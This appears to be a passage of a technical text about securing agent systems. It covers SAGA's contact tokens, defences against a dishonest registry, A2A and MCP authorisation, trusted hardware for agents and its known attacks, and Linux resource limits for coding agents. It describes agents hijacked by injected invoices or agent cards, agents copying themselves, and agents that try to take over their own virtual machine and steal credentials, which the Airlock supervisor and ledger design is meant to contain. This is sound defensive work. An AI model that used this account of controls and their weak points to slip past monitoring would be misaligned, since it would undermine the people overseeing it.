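Tokens can also restrict which agents may contact each other. The firm needs this once Harlow Paper's billing agent tries to contact the payer, because the firm does not control the billing agent. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, also called SAGA, in which a central registry called the Provider introduces agents to each other. The agents then communicate directly.

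Someone at the firm first opens an account. An outside identity service confirms that they are human, and a certificate authority certifies their signing key. They then register the payer under a name that combines their email address with the agent's name. They generate three kinds of key pair for it: one for encrypted connections, a long-term one for access control, and a batch of one-time pairs. They sign and upload the public keys, together with the payer's device and network address. The private keys stay with the payer. The Provider checks that the name and address are unique, verifies the signatures and signs the finished record.

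The firm also sets a contact policy that limits how many one-time keys each caller may have. A rule can name one agent or cover a group, such as every agent at a company, and the most specific matching rule applies. In the example from Syros and colleagues, one rule gives 25 keys to any agent at a company, another gives 10 to the company's calendar agents, and a third gives 15 to Alice's calendar agent. Alice's agent matches all three and gets 15. An agent that matches no rule gets none, and a rule with the value −1 blocks a caller.

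If the firm's policy allows Harlow's billing agent 10 keys, a first contact works like this:

1. Harlow's agent asks the Provider for access to the payer. The Provider finds the matching rule, returns the payer's address and public keys with a single one-time key, and reduces the number remaining to nine.
2. Harlow's agent verifies the signatures on this material and opens an encrypted connection to the payer. Both sides check each other's certificates.
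3. Harlow's agent sends the one-time key and its own record, signed by the Provider. The payer verifies them.
4. The two agents compute the same secret key without sending it to each other.
5. The payer creates a token, encrypts it with the secret key, keeps a copy and sends it to Harlow's agent.
6. Harlow's agent attaches the token to every request. Each time, the payer checks that it issued the token to this caller, that the token has not expired and that some of its requests are left.

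Step 4 uses the Diffie-Hellman method. Both sides know a large prime number *p* and a base *g*. Harlow's agent has a long-term secret *x* and the payer has a one-time secret *y*. Their public keys are gˣ mod p and gʸ mod p, where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. Each side raises the other's public key to the power of its own secret:

(gʸ)ˣ = (gˣ)ʸ = gˣʸ mod p

With p = 23, g = 5, x = 4 and y = 7, the public keys are 4 and 17. Harlow's agent computes 17⁴ mod 23 and the payer computes 4⁷ mod 23, and both get 8. Someone who knows only the public keys would have to find x or y to get the same result. That is easy with a prime as small as 23 but infeasible at the sizes used in practice. SAGA uses an elliptic-curve version of this exchange.

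The token itself contains five values, encrypted under a key *S* derived from the shared secret:

token = Enc_S(N, T_issued, T_expire, Q_max, PAC_caller)

*N* is a nonce, a random number that makes the token unique. The next three values are the issue time, the expiry time and the maximum number of requests. PAC_caller is the caller's public access-control key, which ties the token to Harlow's agent.

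If each token allows 50 requests, the firm can calculate the most that Harlow's agent can send before someone extends its allowance:

10 one-time keys × 50 requests per token = 500 requests

The real number will be lower if some tokens expire before Harlow's agent has used them up. This budget does not limit the rate of requests, so the agent could still send 50 within a second.

The limit also applies to each calling agent separately. If the firm instead gives 10 keys to *every* agent at Harlow, and someone there registers ten agents, together they can make 5,000 requests. The firm could cap this by uploading only 100 keys, but Harlow's ten agents could then use them all and leave none for the other suppliers. It would be safer to name each supplier's agent in its own rule and upload enough keys to cover every rule.

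### Overhead, compromised agents and copies

A caller has to go back to the Provider whenever a token runs out, so the added time for *m* requests is roughly

(round trip to the Provider + 7 ms) × ⌈m / Q_max⌉

The 7 milliseconds cover the cryptography, and the brackets mean rounding up. With a round trip of 150 milliseconds, 100 requests would add 15.7 seconds at one request per token, or 0.3 seconds at 50 requests per token. A larger quota reduces this delay but lets a hijacked agent make more requests before anyone can cut it off.

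Syros and colleagues timed three tasks with a quota of 10 and the two agents and the Provider on different continents. The models alone took between 27 and 364 seconds per task, and SAGA added 0.165 seconds, less than 0.6% of the total even for the quickest task. The Provider took about 0.2 seconds to register each user and each agent, but each registers only once.

The SAGA paper also tests the system against eight kinds of attacker. Seven failed outright, including callers without a valid certificate or token, callers outside the contact policy, and an agent that presented a token issued to another agent. The eighth had a valid token, so SAGA could only limit how long and how often the attacker used it.

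An attacker who takes over a legitimate agent can contact everyone who accepts that agent and use any tokens it already holds. The Provider hands out only one key per request, and each resulting token has its own expiry and quota.

An agent that copies itself cannot register the copy, because only verified people can register agents. If the agent gives the copy its keys and tokens, the copy appears to others as the original. The two should then share one allowance, so copying would not raise the limit of 500. A thief who obtains only the token cannot use it, because the payer also checks the caller's identity.

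Removing a hijacked agent from the contact policy may not cut it off immediately. Syros and colleagues write that removal stops the agent's token from working, but the policy is kept at the Provider, which takes no part in later requests. The payer checks only the caller, the expiry and the quota on each request, so the firm would have to notify the payer as well or accept up to 50 more requests.

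Syros and colleagues presented a later version of the system in 2026, with stronger support for its security. Proofs based on formal models of the protocol show that registration and communication are authenticated and that messages stay secret, provided the cryptography is not broken. According to the presentation, the system does not aim to defend against prompt injection.

### The Provider as a point of failure

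SAGA assumes that the Provider follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn from the data it sees. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026; the last two also worked on SAGA) drops that assumption. Its 16 test attacks show that a compromised Provider could register users without checking their identity, let forbidden callers through, or falsely confirm that it had blocked an agent.

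The strongest remedy is Byzantine replication, which keeps a system correct even if some of its machines send false information. Tolerating *f* such machines takes 3*f* + 1 in total, so a system of four can tolerate one. Ordinary replication, which protects only against crashes, needs 2*f* + 1. With Byzantine replication, the number of messages the machines need to agree on each change grows roughly with the square of the number of machines.

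Laws and colleagues also propose two less demanding remedies, which detect a dishonest Provider instead of preventing it from acting. In monitoring, the cloud operator records all traffic to and from the Provider and compares it with the changes on the database's disks. A change without a matching request, or a request without the right change, reveals the fault. In auditing, users send the Provider test requests whose correct answers they already know. For example, they might register two agents that are not allowed to contact each other and check whether the Provider introduces them.

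| Design | Throughput compared with SAGA | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Byzantine replication | About 1% | Fails if too many machines are dishonest |
| Monitoring | About 95% | Detects misconduct after a short delay; relies on the cloud operator |
| Auditing | About 85% | Detects misconduct only when it affects a test |
| Hybrid | Depends on the mix | Gives full protection only to selected agents |

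The Byzantine version's 1% throughput would matter less to a small firm than to a Provider that serves millions of agents. In a test across several continents, this version added 2.5 seconds to a task, compared with 0.3 seconds for SAGA, while the models took 8 to 34 seconds. The hybrid addresses the low throughput by dividing the registry into parts and using Byzantine replication only for the most sensitive ones. With one such part in ten, the average delay was 0.6 seconds. The firm could put its payer on a Byzantine part and leave the reader on a monitored part.

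For auditing, Laws and colleagues derive the average time until someone notices:

expected time = δ / (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ)

Here *δ* is the time between rounds of tests, *m* is the number of tests in a round, *α* is the share of requests on which the Provider cheats, and *q* is the chance that a test detects cheating. With four tests every 15 seconds and q = 1, a Provider that cheats on 30% of requests would go undetected for about 20 seconds on average, and one that cheats on 1% would go undetected for more than six minutes.

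The formula assumes that the Provider treats test requests like any other request. A Provider that cheated only on requests involving the firm's payer would pass everyone else's tests, so the firm would have to run its own tests that include the payer. Monitoring doesn't have this weakness, and in the experiment it caught every attack. None of these designs stops a Provider that follows the protocol but copies its users' email addresses.

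### What current standards require

SAGA is a research system. Companies that connect agents today are more likely to use A2A, a protocol for messages between agents that Google introduced in 2025, and MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* follows internet standards in using MUST for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for options. Much of what this section has described is not among its requirements.

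According to AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, A2A 1.0 requires encrypted connections in production and requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request. The receiver then decides what an authenticated caller may do. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills and its address. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the card can state which permissions each skill needs, and that an agent can pause mid-task to ask for authorisation. But specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists security schemes and signatures as optional, so a card could be valid without any proof that it came from the agent it describes.

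Authorisation is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) recommends it for connections over the web and advises against using the same procedure for tools that run as local programs. These tools take credentials from their environment instead (WorkOS, 2026). The July 2026 revision keeps both rules.

A service that uses MCP's authorisation must meet stricter conditions. MCP builds on OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to use my account" screens. An authorisation server issues a token, and the tool's server accepts it. The agent must state which tool server the token is for, and that server must check that the token was issued for it. Otherwise a malicious tool could use a token it had received to access another server. MCP's 2026 revision also forbids an agent from using credentials issued by one authorisation server with another. Suresh and Gao note that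 MCP sets no standard for tying a token to the purpose of a single call or the origin of the call's arguments.

The existing OAuth token exchange extension covers part of delegation by letting an agent exchange one token for another that can record both the agent and the person it acts for. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) builds on this by adding an optional field for the agent's operating constraints. The field only records these limits, so a service still has to enforce them. The proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and no working group has adopted it.

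A broader draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, is further along. An IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own version by September 2026. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose employers include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta, combine existing standards in the draft and define no new protocol. According to API Evangelist's summary of the same title, each agent has exactly one identifier and receives short-lived credentials based on attestation, which is evidence of which code it is running. The draft calls fixed API keys, the long-lived passwords that many agents still use, "an antipattern for agent identity", according to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*. The draft is informational, so companies will be free to ignore it even if the IETF publishes it.

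### Valid tokens for bad requests

The payer's harness signs whatever call the model produces, so a request from a model hijacked by an email carries the same valid signature and token as a legitimate one. The token still limits the damage, for example to one payment of at most €1,840 to Harlow Paper, but within that limit the payer might pay an invoice twice or pay for goods that never arrived.

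A valid signature on an agent card likewise does not show that the agent is safe, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out. The card's text also enters the calling agent's context and can carry an injected instruction. The Agentic AI Foundation therefore advises treating cards as untrusted input. A signature does make it easier to trace who supplied a harmful card, which may discourage some companies from supplying one.

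A token also cannot record how many times it has been used, because it is a fixed string. To enforce "one payment only", the gateway has to keep a record of the tokens it has already accepted. If the firm runs two gateways in case one fails, and each keeps its own record, the payer could use a single-payment token once at each and pay €3,680 on a limit of €1,840. The gateways need to share one record and update it before the money is sent.

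Revocation has a similar problem. Subramanian and Sengupta consider it extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to revoke a token that a service checks entirely offline, because the service isn't notified of the revocation. They accept the delay of an online check for each use. The alternative is to make tokens expire quickly. AGENTCAP's payment tokens last 30 seconds and would cause little harm even without revocation, but an attacker could use a token for a two-hour task for up to two hours. Birgisson and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by using a long-lived macaroon that works only with a fresh proof from a revocation service.

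If that service goes down, the gateway must either refuse every payment or risk accepting revoked tokens. The firm can usually delay paying supplier invoices, but on payroll day it would need another way to approve payments, such as having a person confirm them at the bank.

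## Protected hardware and computing on encrypted data

Anyone who obtains the payment gateway's key *K* can issue unlimited payment tokens, and the gateway has to keep *K* in memory. An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the guest, but the host can still read the guest's memory. If the firm rents its servers, a dishonest cloud operator, or an intruder who controls the operator's hypervisor, could copy *K* without interacting with any of the agents.

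A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's own operating system cannot read. Most recent designs protect a whole virtual machine. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX, and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), whose protected virtual machines are called realms.

### How the hardware hides memory

In the AMD and Intel designs, data is readable only inside the processor. An engine on the chip encrypts whatever goes out to the memory modules and decrypts whatever comes back:

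ciphertext = E(M, address, data)

*M* is a key that the host cannot read, and the address is the data's physical location in memory. Because the encryption depends on the address, the same data produces different ciphertext in different places. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that the same data written twice to the same place produces the same ciphertext. Attackers have exploited this.

Encryption alone would let the host rearrange pages of memory or replace a page with an older copy. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes AMD's remedy, a table in which the hardware tracks the owner of every physical page. Arm uses a similar check. According to *Sharing is caring* (2026), each page belongs to one of several "worlds", and programs in the host's world cannot access pages that belong to the realms. A small piece of trusted firmware, the Realm Management Monitor,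 keeps the realms apart from one another.

The host still decides when a protected machine runs and how much memory it gets. It can therefore withhold computing resources from the firm paying for the machine, even though it cannot read the firm's data. The protection gives the firm secrecy and integrity but does not guarantee availability.

The protection also doesn't extend beyond the processor. Large models run on graphics processors with their own memory, which needs a separate protection mechanism, such as the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100. If the firm's agents call an outside model provider, each call sends everything in their context windows off the protected machine.

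### What an attestation report proves

Hidden memory would be of little use if the host could replace the payer with its own program before start-up. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which code is running in a trusted execution environment. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the machine's initial contents, called the measurement. On request, a security processor on the chip signs a report containing the measurement, the configuration, the firmware version and a value chosen by the requester. The reader checks the signature against a certificate chain that ends at the manufacturer's root key.

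The firmware version matters because an attacker might install an old, flawed version and claim to run the latest. AMD counters this by deriving each version's signing key from a secret in the chip. In simplified form, the secret serves as seed number 255, and each lower seed is a hash of the one above it:

seedᵥ₋₁ = H(seedᵥ)

Firmware version 10 receives seed 10. It can hash that seed repeatedly to compute seeds 9, 8 and so on, but it cannot compute seed 11, because reversing the hash is infeasible. Someone who breaks version 10 should therefore be unable to sign as version 11.

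### The planner and the payer attest each other

Suppose the planner has to send the payer the staff's salaries and bank accounts, and the two run in separate protected machines. Before the planner releases the list, their harnesses could proceed as follows:

1. The planner sends the payer a fresh random number.
2. The payer creates a one-time key pair for a Diffie-Hellman exchange. It obtains a report that includes the random number and a hash of its new public key, and sends the planner the report and the key.
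3. The planner checks the certificates, compares the measurement with the payer software that the firm has approved, and rejects outdated firmware. The random number shows that the report is new. The hash shows that nobody has replaced the public key on the way.
4. The payer sends a random number of its own and checks the planner's report in the same way.
5. Both compute the shared key, and the planner encrypts the list with it.

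Ordinary code does all of this, so an injected instruction cannot talk the planner into skipping a step.

The planner's software and the payer's software can't each contain the other's approved measurement, because each hash would then depend on the other and the firm could never compute either. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this circularity with a pair of realms that identify each other by measurement. One realm receives its partner's measurement at start-up, as part of what the hardware measures, and the user later gives the other realm its partner's measurement.

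A more serious problem lies in how attestation is tied to the encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing this, and none prevented a relay in which the client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The attestation identified the software but not the machine it ran on. The flaw affected products including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

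In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) describe their agent platform, Omega, which uses steps much like the first three above to connect with a user. They used an automated tool to prove that a user who accepts the attestation report shares a secret key with a genuine Omega instance. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works correctly. It is probably compatible with the result from Sardar's group, since the diversion they describe leads to a compromised machine.

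### Many agents in one protected machine

Omega places all the agents of an application in one protected virtual machine on an AMD server and runs the model on an Nvidia H100. Omega uses three hardware privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the platform that schedules agents and enforces policies runs at the second, and the agents and the model service run at the lowest. Agents cannot access the network or storage directly.

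Before Omega runs an agent, it fetches the agent's code, the model and any add-on weights from a registry, checks them and measures them. The design also calls for attestation of outside tools. With each result, the user receives a report covering the software, model, policy, request and answer. If someone substituted a cheaper or tampered model, the measurement would differ and the user could reject the result.

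Attesting everything from scratch takes 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for the input and output. Omega reuses the first three measurements, so later requests need only the input and output attested. A new agent on a shared machine starts in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for a protected virtual machine of its own.

In Bodea and colleagues' prototype, each turn of an agent's loop took 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers. The prototype lacked the privilege levels and the verified start-up. The researchers estimate that switching between levels would add less than 0.03%. When agents share a machine, the levels are meant to keep the reader agent from the payer agent's memory, but nobody has tested how well they would separate the agents.

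Omega's policies stopped all the injected attacks in a benchmark where 90 to 100% had succeeded before, though stopping one of the five kinds of attack required the user to refuse a confirmation request. The team wrote the policies with these attacks in mind. Because the policies are ordinary checks on tool calls, the result is little evidence of the hardware's value. The hardware prevents a hostile cloud operator from switching the checks off.

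### Separate realms with shared memory

Giving each agent its own protected machine avoids the shared boundary but makes communication slower. Two such machines normally exchange data through memory that the host can read, so they have to encrypt every message.

CAEC, which Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025) present in *Confidential, Attestable, and Efficient Inter-CVM Communication with Arm CCA*, lets two Arm realms share a memory region that the host cannot access. Each realm's owner first attests the other realm and learns its identifier, which the trusted firmware assigns and includes in the attestation report. The planner's realm could then use the payer's identifier to offer it a region and make that region read-only. The payer's realm must explicitly accept with a region of the same size. The firmware connects the memory only after it has recorded both decisions, and the planner's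 realm can withdraw access at any time.

CAEC used 25 to 209 times fewer processor cycles than messages encrypted with the OpenSSL library, and the gap grew with message size. It was no faster than unencrypted shared memory, so the entire saving comes from leaving out the encryption. The firm would hardly notice the difference for an invoice report of a few hundred bytes, because the agents wait seconds for each model call.

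The saving matters more for large data such as a model. Realms that shared one copy of a model needed 16.6 to 44.4% less memory in total. (The paper's introduction and conclusion give 28.3% as the maximum, but its largest test goes further: three realms with a three-billion-parameter model needed 4,330 MB instead of 7,800.)

AMD's processors cannot support this design without new hardware, because their ownership table allows only one virtual machine per protected page. The processor compares the owner's identifier with that of the running machine on every access, so a second machine cannot use the page. Intel's hardware does not have this obstacle, according to the CAEC paper, but Intel would have to change its trusted software.

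If the planner's realm can still write to the region, the payer should copy each message into private memory before checking it, as Sandlock does with network addresses.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses CAEC's memory to connect an agent, its model and other companies' apps on one phone or similar device. Each part has its own realm because the companies that supply the parts do not trust one another. Queries took at most 5.14% longer than with ordinary processes. Ordinary virtual machines were also slower than processes, so the protected hardware accounted for roughly half of the extra time or less. The test used models of about a billion parameters or fewer, on a board so slow that the fastest query took over 90 seconds. Communication would take up very little of that time, so the percentage could change on faster hardware.

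### A supervisor that the agent cannot reach

Omega, CAEC and AgenTEE mainly protect agents from the host. Airlock also treats the agent as an attacker that may take over the kernel of its own virtual machine and cooperate with a hostile host.

The agent runs in one realm and its supervisor in another. The agent's realm cannot share memory with the host, and its files and network connections all go through the supervisor's realm. The supervisor checks each request against the user's policy. It also keeps the real credentials and gives the agent fake ones, which it swaps for the real ones only in approved requests. An agent that controls its entire realm would therefore still have no real credentials to steal and no way to reach the network except through the supervisor.

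Airlock can also record the agent's actions in an append-only ledger outside the device. A new secure web connection opens only after the ledger confirms the record. If an attacker later takes over the supervisor too, the earlier records survive, though the last few seconds of file activity may be missing.

Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each. Without the ledger, the average task took 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7. Work on the local machine took 33% longer, but most of the total time was spent waiting for the model. The ledger added another 3.6 seconds.

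| System | What each protected machine holds | Tested on | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omega | All agents of an application, plus the model | AMD server with Nvidia H100; privilege levels and verified start-up missing | 7% per turn over ordinary virtual machines, 36% over containers |
| CAEC | One program, which shares memory with others | Radxa board that emulates Arm realms in software | None when a model ran from shared memory |
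| AgenTEE | The agent, the model or an app | Radxa board, as above | Up to 5.14% per query over ordinary processes |
| Airlock | The agent or its supervisor | Radxa board, as above | 7% per task over a single protected machine, 11% with the ledger |

No commercial processor with Arm's extensions was available to the three Arm projects, so their timings are estimates for future hardware. The projects also could not test the hardware protection itself on the board.

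### Attacks on the hardware

If an attacker can forge a report, the planner will hand its secrets to a machine with no protection at all. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, in which researchers with physical access to a server extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, with equipment that cost under $1,000. The underlying fault is the repeating ciphertext. One remedy is to include a value that changes with every write:

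ciphertext = E(M, address, counter, data)

Intel's earlier design for personal computers varied its encryption in this way, which *TEE Anchor* says made it resistant to such attacks. Existing server chips would need a new encryption engine to do the same. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel and AMD consider physical attacks on memory out of scope, and that AMD plans no firmware update.

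The DDRop attack exploits a related gap. Server memory encryption does not show whether data is current, so a processor may accept an old value as the current one (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the payer has spent €4,800 of its €5,000 daily limit but reads an earlier total of €1,000. It would then approve another €4,000. The firm could guard against this by having the bank enforce the same limit independently.

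Physical attacks are harder in a guarded data centre, but some recent attacks need only software. *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor could bypass the set-up of AMD's page-ownership table, then read protected memory or forge reports. *SKYFALL* describes how protected data can leak through traces left in the processor's cache. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips. Whoever holds that secret can sign as any firmware version, so a firmware update no longer restores trust. The planner should refuse reports from those chips unless the firm trusts their operator anyway.

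All three software attacks require control of the host. A hijacked reader inside its own virtual machine would first have to break out of it, so the firm's agents are still separated at least as well as they would be without the special hardware. But the firm can no longer be sure that it can ignore a dishonest cloud operator.

Anyone relying on an attestation report also has to trust the manufacturer, because the signature on every report traces back to the manufacturer's root key. It is hard for outsiders to check whether that trust is justified, because AMD's security processor runs proprietary software. Arm puts more of the protection into firmware, and the Realm Management Monitor has an openly available reference version of under 30,000 lines.

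### Genuine software with a deceived model

An attestation report describes the software at start-up. If the payer later reads a forged invoice, its measurement stays the same, so the planner's checks still succeed. The Airlock paper states that attestation does not prove that an agent is honest.

Chains of agents raise a further difficulty, because the payer may have attested the planner and still know nothing about the reader whose report the planner passed on. Omega can cover such a chain when all the agents run on its platform. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) list attestation across longer chains as an open problem and find no established framework that combines the available hardware to protect a whole agent system.

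### Encrypted computation and proofs

Cryptography offers three ways to protect a computation without relying on a chip's manufacturer.

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For a function *f*, there is a matching operation *F* on ciphertexts:

Decrypt(F(Encrypt(x))) = f(x)

A firm could encrypt its payroll, have a cloud agent add up the encrypted salaries, and decrypt the total itself. Neither the agent nor the cloud operator would see the salaries or the total. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of computing on encrypted data at a factor of 100 to 10,000. Language models are a particularly poor fit because the usual schemes work best with additions and multiplications and have to approximate many of a model's other steps.

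In multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. Each party splits its number into random shares, for example *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ mod *p*, so that neither share alone reveals anything about *x*. The firm's agent could enter the highest price the firm will pay, and Harlow Paper's agent could enter the lowest price Harlow Paper will accept. Both would learn only whether a deal is possible. The parties can add numbers by adding their shares, but multiplications and comparisons generally require messages between them, and a language model needs a vast number of these operations for every word. Forough and colleagues give the same range of overhead for multi-party computation as for homomorphic encryption.

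A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Harlow's agent could prove that a particular model produced its answer while keeping the model's weights secret. This would provide part of what attestation provides, without a trusted chip. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, although checking it can be quick. Proofs about small calculations are much more realistic. For instance, the agent could prove that the day's payments total no more than €5,000 without revealing who received them.

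The average task in the Airlock test spent 65 seconds on model calls. If those calls ran 100 times slower, they would take nearly two hours, and at 10,000 times slower they would take over a week. Because of slowdowns on this scale, Forough and colleagues consider homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation impractical for interactive work with models of a billion parameters or more. The firm could still use multi-party computation for a single comparison, such as checking whether the amount on its purchase order matches the one in Harlow's records.

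## Limits on processor time and memory

Protected hardware can hide the payer's memory from the host, but it does not ensure that the payer gets enough memory. If the reader runs on the same machine and opens an enormous attachment, the payer may slow down or crash. Engineers call a program that disrupts others this way a noisy neighbour. Linux's main defence is control groups (cgroups), which cap the total resources a set of processes can use.

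### What Linux can cap

*Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the official Linux documentation, describes cgroups as a tree. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and any process it starts begins in the same group. A group can have child groups, which divide up their parent's resources. No child can exceed its parent's limits, so the firm could let the reader's harness subdivide its allowance without letting it take more.

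| Control | Linux setting | Default | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor share | cpu.weight | 100 | Busy groups divide the processor in proportion to their weights |
| Processor quota | cpu.max | No cap | The group waits for the next period |
| Soft memory limit | memory.high | No cap | The kernel slows the group and reclaims memory from it |
| Hard memory limit | memory.max | No cap | The kernel reclaims memory and, if that fails, kills a process in the group |
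| Memory protection | memory.low, memory.min | None | The kernel reclaims memory from other groups first |
| Process count | pids.max | No cap | Attempts to start another process fail |

Weights count only for groups that want the processor at that moment:

share of group i = wᵢ / (sum of the weights of all active groups)

If the payer has a weight of 300 and the reader 100, the payer gets three quarters of the processor while both are busy. Either can use all of it while the other is idle.

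A quota limits how much processor time a group may use in each period, normally 100 milliseconds, even if the machine is otherwise idle. With a quota of 50 milliseconds, a script that runs on four cores at once uses up its allowance in 12.5 milliseconds and waits for the other 87.5.

Memory is harder to share than processor time, because it holds data that a program still needs. The kernel can give the processor to another program at any moment, but to reclaim memory it has to drop cached copies of files or move data to disk. Linux therefore has no weights for memory, only limits and protections. A group can exceed its soft limit in extreme conditions, and the kernel never kills a process for this. At the hard limit, the kernel normally kills a single process. The firm can configure it to kill the whole group instead, so that part of a program isn't left running without the rest.

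The number of processes needs a separate cap because a script that keeps starting copies of itself can use up the machine's process IDs before it reaches any memory limit.

### Containers and Kubernetes

Container software uses cgroups to enforce its limits. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, lets the operator set a request and a limit for each resource. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, the processor request typically becomes a weight and the processor limit becomes a quota. Kubernetes uses the memory request mainly to choose a machine with room for the container, and exceeding the memory limit can get a process killed. Slowing a container before it reaches its memory limit was still an experimental feature in version 1.36.

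Both numbers are optional, and Kubernetes' *Policies* states that containers run with unbounded compute resources by default. If the firm requests 256 MB for the reader and sets no limit, Kubernetes will place the reader on any machine with 256 MB unreserved, and the reader can then use all the memory on that machine.

Administrators can close this gap with two policies. A LimitRange gives every container a default limit and can set a maximum. A ResourceQuota caps the total for a namespace, a named part of the cluster that might belong to one team. On a cluster with 32 GB of memory, for example, one team could have 20 GB and another 10 GB, with 2 GB in reserve. Kubernetes checks both policies only when someone creates or changes a workload, so lowering a quota does not affect an agent already running.

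By default, Kubernetes does not limit how many processes a pod (one or more containers that run together) can have, according to *4.2.13 Ensure that a limit is set on pod PIDs* from the security company Tenable. An administrator can set a cap on each machine that applies to each pod there. Kubernetes' *KEP-6063* proposes letting a pod set a lower cap of its own.

### Memory use that jumps between tool calls

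These controls work best when the operator knows roughly how much a program will need. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents' needs are much less predictable. The researchers recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on software tasks, 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on the test machine's own graphics processor. They ran each agent in a container without resource limits and sampled its processor and memory use every second.

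Before the heavier tool calls in a run, an agent used about 185 MB of memory, mostly for the harness. Tests, package installations and similar commands raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, often for only a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB. Reserving the peak for that agent would have left about 93% of the memory idle on average. A hard limit near the average would have killed the command that caused the peak.

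A tool's name is a poor predictor of how much memory a call will need. Agents ran both Git commands and test suites through the same Bash tool. With Haiku, Git commands added 13.5 MB of memory on average, while one test command in 20 added more than 518 MB. Past use does not predict future use reliably either. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks, and three attempts at one task took 222, 259 and 402 seconds and produced three different solutions. Agents also tended to repeat a failing test several times in a row. Up to 502 MB of memory built up over such a series, so a limit that is high enough for the first run may be too low for later ones.

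Memory was also scarcer than processor capacity. If each agent needs 2 to 4 GB at its peak, a machine with 128 GB can reserve enough memory for only 32 to 64 agents. Zheng and colleagues estimate that this many agents would use less than 36% of the test machine's processor capacity.

An operator could run a program that watches memory use and adjusts the limits, but it may react too late. Zheng and colleagues put the delay at tens of milliseconds. At the fastest growth they recorded, about 3 GB per second, an agent would take another 150 MB in 50 milliseconds. Kubernetes can change a running container's limits without a restart (stable since version 1.35), but its automatic adjustments take far longer than a two-second spike.

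Killing is a wasteful fallback. If the harness dies, the agent can lose the conversation and its intermediate results. Runs in this study averaged 6 to 11 minutes, depending on the model, but a longer run could lose hours of work. Restarting also takes time, since starting the container and the harness accounted for 31 to 48% of total task time. The second attempt may then take a different route and fail where the first would have succeeded.

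The loss is smaller if the harness runs outside the sandbox, as it now does in Claude Cowork, because the kernel can then kill a runaway script without affecting the conversation. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and deletes whole sandboxes while agents wait for the model, then rebuilds them before the next tool call. A program outside the sandbox keeps the conversation, and a permanent folder keeps the files. The system deletes a sandbox only after checking that no running process holds anything the agent still needs. In live runs, 93.4% of the pauses between actions passed this check on one benchmark, and all of them passed on another. Each deletion and rebuild took about two seconds on average on the first benchmark.

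### AgentCgroup's group for each tool call

AgentCgroup, the controller that Zheng and colleagues built, applies limits to individual tool calls. When the agent runs a shell command, a wrapper program creates a child group inside the agent's group and moves the command into it. The wrapper records the command's peak memory and running time, and removes the child group when the command ends. The limits on the agent's group still cap its total use. A limit on the child group can therefore slow a test suite without slowing the harness.

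The second part of the design avoids the delay of an outside monitor by using eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small, automatically checked programs into the kernel. One such program gives urgent tool calls priority on the processor. Another runs when a group exceeds its memory limit and delays the process requesting more. If the memory pressure continues, AgentCgroup can freeze the whole group, which stops its processes but keeps their data in memory.

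In the third part, the agent may declare before a tool call that it expects high or low memory use, and the wrapper sets the soft limit accordingly. If the kernel kills the command or slows it too much, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the command's output, with the peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. The agent might then run one test file instead of the whole suite.

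The declaration is only a request, like a budget written into a prompt. A hijacked reader could declare every command demanding, so the firm would still need a hard limit on the reader's whole group.

### The replay test and later comparisons

Zheng and colleagues tested a prototype by replaying the recorded memory use of three agents at 50 times the original speed. The high-priority agent peaked at 421 MB, and the two low-priority agents peaked at 406 MB each. Together they could need 1,233 MB, but their combined limit was 1,100 MB.

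| Measure | Without AgentCgroup | With AgentCgroup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents that finished under the 1,100 MB cap | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Delay in 95th-percentile memory requests by the high-priority agent, under a looser 1,300 MB cap | 70.97 ms | 50.14 ms |

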